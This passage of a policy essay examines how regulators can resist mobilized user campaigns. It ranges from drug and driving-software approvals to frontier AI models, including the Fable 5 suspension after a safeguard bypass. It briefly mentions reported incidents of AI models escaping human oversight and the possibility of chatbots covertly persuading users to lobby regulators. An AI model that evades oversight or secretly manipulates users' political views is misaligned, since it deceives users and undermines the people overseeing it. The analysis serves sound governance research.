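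Limits on use should match the evidence. Biogen had tested aducanumab only in people with mild cognitive impairment or mild Alzheimer's disease, but the FDA recommended and approved a label that covered other stages too. According to the House committees, Biogen accepted the broader label despite internal reservations. A narrow limit means fewer people lose the product if it fails. It also denies the product to some people it would help, so the approval should state what evidence would widen the limit.

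The conditions should specify what data the company must send, in what form and by what date. For driving software, the data would include the distance driven, every collision, and the software version in use at the time. A missed report should itself suspend the approval, because otherwise a company could avoid a bad result by sending nothing.

A permission with an expiry date ends unless the authority renews it, whereas the FDA has to act to remove a drug whose confirmatory trial has failed. But companies may not invest in a product they might have to withdraw within a year. The date could also lead to a rushed decision, as the FDA's review deadlines have, so the data should arrive several months earlier. The authority should require the company to tell buyers the expiry date and, if the law allows, to refund them if the permission ends.

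The approval also needs a numerical trigger for suspension. Suppose similar cars driven by hand have one injury collision per 2 million km in cities, and cars with the new software will drive about 20 million km each quarter. If the software is as safe as the drivers, it will average 10 injury collisions a quarter. A trigger of 17 collisions would then suspend it by chance in about 2.7% of quarters, if collisions happen independently. Software that doubled the risk would average 20 collisions and reach the trigger in 78% of quarters. A trigger of 14 would suspend the riskier software in 93% of quarters, but would also suspend software as safe as the drivers in about 14%.

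The authority should choose how many collisions over a given distance will trigger suspension before it approves the system, while nobody knows whom that limit will embarrass. It should publish equivalent limits for longer and shorter distances, because a growing fleet will have more collisions even if the software stays equally safe. Some events, such as a company hiding evidence about a crash, should lead to suspension the first time they happen. The approval should name the official responsible, make suspension automatic, and require anyone who wants to lift it to sign a public explanation.

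### A case with 40,000 emails

In this invented case, a vehicle authority is assessing software that drives on city streets while the driver supervises. The carmaker already sells a highway version, and 500 owners are trying the city version under a test permit. The authority has published its criteria and promised a decision by 30 June. On Monday 4 May, the carmaker sends its customers an in-app message with a ready-made email asking the authority for approval "without further delay".

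By that evening, 9,000 emails have arrived. A clerk saves the prompt, redirects the mail and posts one public reply, as RDW did. The reply explains that the number of messages will not affect the decision and links to a short form for reporting faults. Answering the eventual 40,000 emails at three minutes each would take 2,000 hours. On Tuesday the authority sends the company its questions. A week later the company hands over the prompt and reveals that it also paid for a motoring club's mailing.

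By day 10 the authority has received all 40,000 emails. Software finds that 37,200 senders used the company's text unchanged, 1,900 added to it and 900 wrote their own letters. Staff read the 2,800 emails that contain the senders' own words. They also read a random sample of 400 supposedly unchanged emails and find nothing the software missed. Because a sample of that size could still miss added text in up to about 280 of the 37,200, the authority keeps the fault-reporting form open.

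Most of the faults in the emails are already in the file, but three are new. One tester says the software stopped on tram tracks at a junction, 26 owners say the camera doesn't notice when they look away while wearing certain sunglasses, and nine say the software misreads a speed sign outside schools. The assessors, who signed a draft recommending approval before they saw the summary, test all three. The car stops on the tracks at two of eight similar junctions, and the camera fault is real, but the car reads the school signs correctly.

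The company corrects the camera software. The authority moves the decision to 14 July so it can retest the software, and publishes the reason the same day. It then approves the system for 12 months on streets without trams, with a collision trigger of 17 per 20 million km. In the published decision, the authority describes the two confirmed faults and the conditions they led to, and states that it gave no weight to the request for a faster decision.

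| Task | Staff hours |
|---|---|
| Saving the prompt, redirecting the mail and posting one reply | 6 |
| Questioning the company and checking its answers | 5 |
| Grouping the emails with software | 8 |
| Reading 2,800 emails with the senders' own words | 47 |
| Reading 400 unchanged emails as a check | 7 |
| Writing and checking the summary | 25 |
| Testing three reported faults and the camera correction | 60 |
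| Writing the published account of the campaign | 16 |
| Total | 174 |

The total is about 16 seconds per email, and a third of that time was spent on tests that made the product safer. Reading all 40,000 emails at a minute each would have taken 667 hours, or about four months of one person's time.

### A reviewer's test for distortion

An outside reviewer should first list every change made after the campaign started, including changes to the standards, tests, timetable and conditions, and then check whether new evidence explains each one. In the invented case, the authority moved the decision date by two weeks and added two conditions. The confirmed faults explain all three changes, and the authority would have acted the same way if its own testers had found the faults.

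Next, the reviewer should find out whether staff objected, by reading their drafts and interviewing them, including those who have since left. Finally, the reviewer should check how the authority treated comparable applicants. If it also postponed a decision on another carmaker's application so that it could retest a similar camera, the two-week delay is ordinary practice. If it had instead shortened the tests for this company alone, against written objections and without new evidence, the reviewer would have strong grounds to find distortion.

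The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) made such a comparison of accelerated approvals in *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*, which examined 24 drugs and raised concerns about three. These were aducanumab, the Duchenne drug eteplirsen and Makena, according to Fierce Pharma's *Government watchdog recommends tweaks to FDA accelerated approval program*. The FDA had approved all three despite concerns from its own reviewers or outside advisers, and for two it had used analyses that were not in the company's original plan. But the inspector general found no malfeasance or systemic problem, BioCentury's *HHS OIG highlights flaws in three accelerated approvals* (2025) reported. The FDA agreed to keep better records of its dealings with companies but rejected a recommendation to send more applications to its internal council on accelerated approval.

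Aducanumab does badly on most of the test. The FDA spent nine months considering it for ordinary approval, then switched to accelerated approval, which it granted after a three-week review. The House committees' list of findings includes no new trial result that would explain the switch, and experts inside the agency had raised concerns about the data. This is good evidence that something other than new facts changed the decision, but it does not show whether the cause was patients' pressure, the company's close contact with officials or the officials' own hopes for the drug. To separate these causes, a reviewer would need the date of each change and a complete log of contacts, which the FDA did not have.

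One unexplained change is weak evidence of distortion if the authority often makes such changes when there is no campaign. The test can also miss distortion. Officials who expect a campaign may soften the criteria before publishing them, and a director who gives in may offer a respectable technical reason for the change. Reviewers should ask who proposed each criterion as well as who later changed it.

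### Whether insulation makes regulators deaf

This separation may seem designed to keep the public out. In 2021, Free Press' *Pro-Democracy Groups and Leaders Urge Federal Agencies Not to Silence Public* warned that the draft ACUS recommendation might "denigrate" mass comments as disruptive. Two senior EPA lawyers, Garbow and McDermott (2014), had argued in *Comments on Rulemaking vs. Democracy* that form letters show an agency how widely people share a group's values and how many know about an issue. They said the letters also give a voice to people near a polluting plant who seldom take part, and that the government should not decide in advance whose participation counts.

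Campaigns can also supply nearly all the public participation in a consultation. EIPA's *Campaigns and Consultations* describes an EU consultation on corporate governance that received 472,066 responses, of which 855 came from outside campaigns. If officials had ignored the campaigns, they would have ignored 99.8% of respondents.

These are good reasons for an authority to listen to the public when it sets its criteria. The public is entitled to help decide how much extra risk to cyclists would justify a less tiring commute, because that is a question of values. The answer then applies to every company, and cyclists can take part on the same terms as car owners. A campaign for one product mostly brings in people who want that product. Even Garbow and McDermott agree that a majority of comments should not determine a rule, and there is less reason for a majority to determine whether a particular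 car is safe.

This reply works only if ordinary people take part in setting the criteria, which they usually don't. In the Regulatory Transparency Project's *Deep Dive Episode 151*, the political scientist Steven Balla, a co-author of the EPA study, said that most proposed rules still attract only a few comments, from organizations that comment regularly. Few drivers or cyclists will study draft criteria for software that nobody can yet buy. The authority has to seek them out, for example with preference studies and meetings in the places where companies plan to test.

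A campaign may still raise a question of values that the criteria leave out. For example, blind people might point out that the criteria for robotaxis give no weight to being able to travel alone. The authority should then consult everyone affected about changing the criteria for all applicants, and meanwhile decide the pending application under the existing ones. If those criteria require a refusal, blind people may wait months longer for a service that the new criteria would allow. The authority can shorten that wait by letting the company reuse its test results when it applies again.

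## What changes when the product is a frontier AI model

A procedure for handling campaigns works best when the authority has a decision date, published criteria and the legal power to refuse approval. The European Union, Britain and the United States each lack at least one of these for frontier AI models, which are general-purpose models at or near the limit of current capability.

### Who can decide what in December 2026

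The EU's AI Office supervises models mainly after release. Providers must notify it of models with systemic risks, which by default include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can fine a provider, demand information, evaluate a model and, if necessary, order the provider to restrict or withdraw it. European users are therefore more likely to campaign against a withdrawal than for an approval. The Commission is still settling its procedure for enforcing the AI Act against AI systems. In November, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, asked in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* for better protection of outsiders who give the Commission information.

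The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, test models by agreement with the companies. Neither can forbid a release on its own authority. California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier models, but the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* describes them as based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

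The US federal government's position is less clear. The executive order of June 2026 disclaims mandatory licensing, though NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the government benchmark it sets up could support a licensing system later. Just Security points out that the administration could not lawfully have created such a system without authority from Congress. Yet that same month the government used export controls to cut off Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June for about 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The general release followed on 9 July, after the administration gave what Axios called a green light.

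Officials describe their role inconsistently. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) quotes a White House official denying that the White House approves private companies' releases. But according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. A company in this position can campaign for something very like an approval, but it has no published criteria to meet and no right of appeal.

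On 29 September, six companies signed a White House accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of its terms as "police yourselves". The president also plans a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

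*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three stronger regulatory systems that members of Congress have proposed. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Power over release |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
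| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organizations | The government could block dangerous models, but would set no binding safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release |

The MONITOR Act would create an approval decision every time a company had an advanced model ready, and each decision could become the target of a campaign. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company would have less reason to mobilize its users until officials moved to block a model. Neither bill is law. The SAFE AI Act is not law either, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

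### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

Governments have made very few decisions about whether to approve frontier models, so evidence of user pressure on those decisions is scarce. The nearest case is from Italy, where a regulator used existing law to suspend ChatGPT in 2023, when the public was already using it, and then reversed the decision.

On 30 March 2023 the Italian data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much data to train its models, did not inform the people whose data it collected, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the next day. On 11 April the Garante set out conditions and said it would lift the order if OpenAI met the main ones by 30 April. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April.

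OpenAI's changes are the best-supported explanation for the Garante's reversal. The company published an explanation of how it used personal data in training, gave Europeans a form to object to that use, and asked Italian users to confirm they were adults or had a parent's permission. These changes corresponded to conditions the Garante had published more than two weeks earlier, so anyone could compare the two.

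Politicians may have affected how quickly the Garante set its conditions, which came 12 days after the order. Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister, had called the block disproportionate within days. But OpenAI's executives had also met the Garante by video on 5 April and offered to cooperate, which explains the speed just as well.

Users seem to have contributed least. There is no sign that OpenAI asked them to write to the Garante, and many apparently found ways around the block. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) found that Italian programmers' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days of the block and then recovered, while Italians' use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose. People who can get around a ban have less reason to campaign against it than patients waiting for a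 drug, who seldom have a way around.

Public impatience could have influenced what the Garante postponed. The Garante had suspended ChatGPT partly because it lacked age checks, but it let the service return when users only had to state their age, and gave OpenAI until 30 September to introduce age verification. This may have been a concession or a sensible conditional approval. In January 2025 the Garante blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek after the companies behind it replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The contrast suggests that a company's cooperation matters a lot, though DeepSeek was also new to most Italians, so fewer people would have missed it.

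### The suspension of Fable 5

The American case has more to do with the dangers of frontier models, but officials have explained it less fully. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version for selected partners that had fewer safeguards. Three days later the government barred foreign nationals from using either model, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it cut off access for all users.

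Security experts objected quickly. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, organized an open letter arguing that the government had taken the best tools away from the people who repair software. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) counted nearly 150 signers by 16 June. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) called the group loosely organized, and there is no sign that Anthropic prompted the letter, so it doesn't count as mobilized user pressure.

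The general public was much quieter. *Restore public access to Claude Fable 5*, a petition started on 13 June on behalf of "hundreds of millions of legitimate users", appears to have 49 signatures.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which the company says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic had also promised the government expanded access to future models before their release. Tom's Hardware attributes the end of the standoff to the new classifier. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests, so users got back a slightly less useful model.

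The letter probably gave officials little new evidence. Its signers argued that other leading models had the same weakness, but Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), published the day before the letter, reported that Anthropic had already told officials this. The letter could still have made the suspension more embarrassing to maintain.

How well the filter explains the lifting of the controls depends on how dangerous the bypass was, and accounts of that conflict. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities, and that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the one demonstration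 attack in Amazon's report. The filter is a good reason for lifting the controls if the first account is right, but if Anthropic is right, it fixed a minor problem and officials may have needed a respectable reason to back down. An outside reviewer would need the government's own test results to determine which account is correct.

### A billion users and a new model every few weeks

More than a billion people use AI. If one in 10,000 of them wrote to an agency, it would receive more than 100,000 messages. A campaign of that size would increase pressure on politicians, who would all hear from constituents and might then press the agency. The messages would add little to the agency's evidence, because most people have never used a model that is still awaiting approval. Most users can also switch to a rival product, so they have less reason to write. The campaign to keep GPT-4o was an exception,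 because its supporters wanted that particular model.

Frequent releases give companies more reason to fight a delay. GPT-5.6 reached its first customers 17 days after Fable 5's launch. If a new model leads the market for 60 days, an 18-day suspension takes up 30% of that time. The public has less reason to object, because a comparable model will probably be released soon. We should therefore expect more pressure from companies and their business customers than from ordinary users.

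Frequent releases also make user pressure harder to resist. A company can reuse the same mailing list every few weeks, and the agency has less time to check each batch of messages. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a requirement to test models before release is only as strong as CAISI's capacity, so the agency would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every release. An overstretched agency might approve a model to clear its backlog, and a campaign could determine which model it approves first.

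### A product that can draft its users' letters

Uber and TikTok showed large numbers of users much the same appeal. A chatbot could raise the subject in conversation, answer each person's doubts and write a letter in that person's style. The letters would not share a template that officials could spot. This difference from cars and drugs could strengthen pressure more than any other, although there is no public evidence that an AI company has used its chatbot this way.

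Experiments show that chatbots can change political opinions. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 models. The most persuasive setup moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. More than a third of the effect remained a month after some of the conversations.

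Opinions about well-known candidates moved less. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points toward her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, the shifts were closer to ten points. Few people have firm views about whether to approve an AI model, so public opinion on approval may be easier to change than voters' choice of president.

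An AI writing assistant can also change the writer's opinions. Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, gave people an assistant whose suggested phrases favored one side of a question. The writers' own views moved toward that side, and most did not notice. Warning them about the bias did not prevent the shift. Someone who asks a company's chatbot for help with a letter to a regulator could come to sincerely hold the company's opinion, and would confirm it if an official called.

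These studies show what models can do when researchers set them up to persuade paid volunteers. None measured whether people went on to contact an official, which takes more effort than rating their agreement on a survey. Even a tiny effect could matter at this scale. If conversations with 10 million users raised the share who write to the agency from 0.10% to 0.15%, it would receive 5,000 more letters. But a company caught using its model this way would give its critics their best argument, as TikTok did when its notifications confirmed what some members of Congress feared about the app.

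### Harm to outsiders and disputed tests

Third-party risk is possible harm to people who neither use a product nor chose to accept its risks. For example, criminals could use a model to attack a hospital whose patients have never heard of the model. Like the pedestrians a car might hit, those patients won't write to the regulator beforehand, so the mail will favor approval. But defenders can use the same model to protect the hospital, as the signers of the Fable 5 letter argued, and the regulator can legitimately weigh that benefit. Organized safety groups also partly offset the pressure from users, because they speak for possible victims of AI much more loudly than anyone speaks for cyclists in a vehicle approval.

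The lack of an agreed measure of safety strengthens user pressure. Campaigns by patients had most to gain when officials could read the evidence either way, and almost all evidence about frontier models is ambiguous in this way. A vehicle authority can count collisions per kilometer, but nobody can run a trial to find out how often a model would help someone shut down a power grid. Companies' own limits don't settle whether a model is safe either. Fortune reported that in OpenAI's tests on the browsers Firefox and Chrome, the top version of GPT-5.6 found the beginnings of an attack but produced no working one, which kept it below the company's "Cyber Critical" threshold. The government still asked for a restricted launch.

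Anthropic acknowledges that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a "jailbreak", a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a scale based on four criteria: how much more the technique lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack then requires, and how easily others could find the technique. Such a scale would give officials a firmer basis for decisions than news coverage. But the companies writing it sell the models it would apply to, and a government would still have to decide which score justifies a suspension.

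### Political money on both sides

AI companies and their investors can also press governments through political groups that involve no users. Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped fund Leading the Future, a political committee that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. It supports candidates who favor light national rules over separate state laws. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. A group's position on regulation therefore does not show whether an AI company funds it. Transformer, Hashim and colleagues' publication, predicts that spending in the 2028 election will far exceed spending in the 2026 midterms.

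Officials should ask the same questions about campaigns for stricter rules as about a company's campaign: who organized and paid for it, whether its supporters are real and knew what they were signing, and whether its claims can be checked. In September, the environmental group 350 Bay Area posted *Create Strong AI Regulation, Antitrust Standards, and Product Liability*, a prewritten letter to state officials, on Resistbot, a service that delivers such messages. The page names the organizer and shows 28 signers. Anyone can pay to have the appeal texted to more people, at $10 for about 160 people. Waymo's form letter used the same technique. The organizer is public, so this isn't astroturfing, but an official who receives one of these letters should ask who paid for the texts.

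Larger safety campaigns are also open about what they want. In *AISN #83*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe Team Human, a public movement for an international agreement to slow AI down. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, wrote to the Senate asking for binding standards and mandatory independent audits. Officials can investigate the incidents the groups cited, in which AI models escaped human oversight. The groups also wrote that advanced AI poses "plausibly existential" risks, a judgment that no single incident can confirm. The groups' reputations are no better evidence of danger than the signatures of 150 security experts are of safety.

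The Fable 5 letter meets this standard fairly well, because its organizer and signers were public and some of its technical claims could be tested. But the signers had interests too. SC Media identified Stamos as the chief product officer of Corridor, and Katie Moussouris, an early signer who runs a security firm, had received Amazon's report from Anthropic. The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* noted reports that some signers had spent April warning about the dangers of Mythos. These connections are reasons to check the letter's claims, but they don't show that the claims were wrong.

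Campaigns by developers and safety groups are more appropriate when aimed at legislators than at an agency deciding on one model. Voters and companies are entitled to argue about how much risk the law should allow. Once Congress has settled that, the agency should give a safety group's mass mailing against a model as little weight as the developer's mailing in favor of it.

### Thresholds fixed in advance

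Before any company applies, a new body could publish the test results that would make it refuse or restrict a model. As with other products, this would make later concessions easy to see. But new capabilities in frontier models can make a threshold obsolete within months, and developers may train their models to pass a known test. The body could keep its thresholds current by revising them on fixed dates, perhaps every six months, so that a pending application doesn't set the timetable. It could also publish the passing scores but keep the test questions secret, which would make it harder to train a model for the test.

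The US government has kept its whole testing framework secret. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition from the left and right wants it published, and that open-source developers were largely left out when companies previewed it. Some secrecy is reasonable, because attackers could use a full list of tests to learn what evaluators look for. But outsiders can't tell whether a campaign distorted a decision if the criteria for it are secret.

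### Staged release

Releasing a model to a few customers first, as OpenAI did by giving GPT-5.6 to 20 companies, makes mistakes easier to reverse and gives officials evidence from real use. But OpenAI objected that this kind of government access process "keeps the best tools from users" and should not become the long-term default. Customers without access are an obvious group to mobilize, and the 20 companies will resist losing the model if tests go badly.

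The choice of early customers also affects the evidence, because a developer's "trusted partners" are likely to be well disposed to it. The body should add testers it chooses itself, including some who protect hospitals or power grids and don't buy the model. It should also publish in advance the results that will trigger each wider stage of release, so that a company has less to gain from asking officials to move faster.

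### Disclosure and limits on political prompts

A law could require AI companies to give the regulator a copy of every political appeal they make inside their products, with the number of people who saw it. The EU already requires political advertisements to name their sponsors, and since October 2025 its rules have covered paid messages designed to influence a legislative or regulatory process. Disclosure may do little for users, since warnings did not protect people from a biased writing assistant, but officials would no longer have to reconstruct a campaign from the letters they receive.

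A ban on such appeals would go further. It would prevent notifications like the one that flooded Congress with calls in 2024, and stop companies from using a product that people trust for advice as a lobbying tool. But the free-speech objections are serious. American courts strongly protect speech about government, including speech by companies, and the Constitution guarantees the right to petition. Users may also have no other way to learn that officials are about to remove a service they rely on. A ban on open appeals would probably fail in an American court, while the Supreme Court has often upheld disclosure requirements.

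A narrower law could forbid only concealed persuasion, such as secretly instructing a chatbot to favor its maker's position when someone asks about AI regulation. This is easier to justify because users can't discount an influence they don't know about. But to enforce it, officials would have to examine how a model answers political questions, and some would be tempted to change answers they disliked. The James Madison Institute warns that vetting models before release lets a government extract concessions from companies, including restrictions on speech. The body that approves models therefore shouldn't also enforce this law. A regulator of lobbying, which can't delay a release, could enforce it with less risk.

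### Independent funding

Testing every major model requires expensive staff and computers. Fees from developers could pay for them and would grow with the industry, as drug companies' fees did for the FDA. But the Institute for Security and Technology counts only about five frontier labs, so if they paid equal shares, each would supply about a fifth of the fee income. A company that threatened to stop developing frontier models or move abroad would also threaten the regulator's budget. Annual funding from Congress would avoid this but expose the regulator to pressure from legislators whom companies and campaigns can lobby.

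A levy set by a formula for several years, payable whether or not a company has an application pending, would leave both with less leverage. But a body with guaranteed money can become slow or careless, and hard to correct quickly, so the legislature should review its work when the levy comes up for renewal. Help in kind can also give applicants leverage. Anthropic has offered the US government computing power for testing and staff to work beside its evaluators. That may be the quickest way to test a new model well, but a body that cannot run its tests without the applicant's help will find it hard to refuse approval.

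Private assessors, which the MONITOR and FRONTIER bills rely on, raise a similar problem. If developers can choose and pay their own assessors, lenient ones will attract more business. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent because there are so few labs.

### Protected staff

Evaluators who can lose their jobs over an unpopular finding have reason to soften it. A law could give the evaluation body's leaders fixed terms, let evaluators put objections on file, and bar them from joining a developer for a year or two after leaving. The last rule would make recruitment harder, because AI companies employ most of the experts and pay far more than governments. The SAFE AI Act's plan to place evaluators inside companies would give them a much closer view of each model, but evaluators who work alongside developers for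 years may start to share their aims. Rotating evaluators between companies would limit this, but they would know each system less well.

Strong protection also weakens democratic accountability, since voters cannot remove officials who turn out to be too cautious or too lax. An elected government should arguably answer for the decision to release a model that might cause a catastrophe. All three bills would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can dismiss at will, and American law may limit how far Congress can shield senior officials from dismissal. The law should therefore mainly protect the evaluators and their findings. If it required the regulator to publish the evaluators' signed recommendation before the secretary decided, the secretary could still overrule them, but would have to do so publicly and give reasons.
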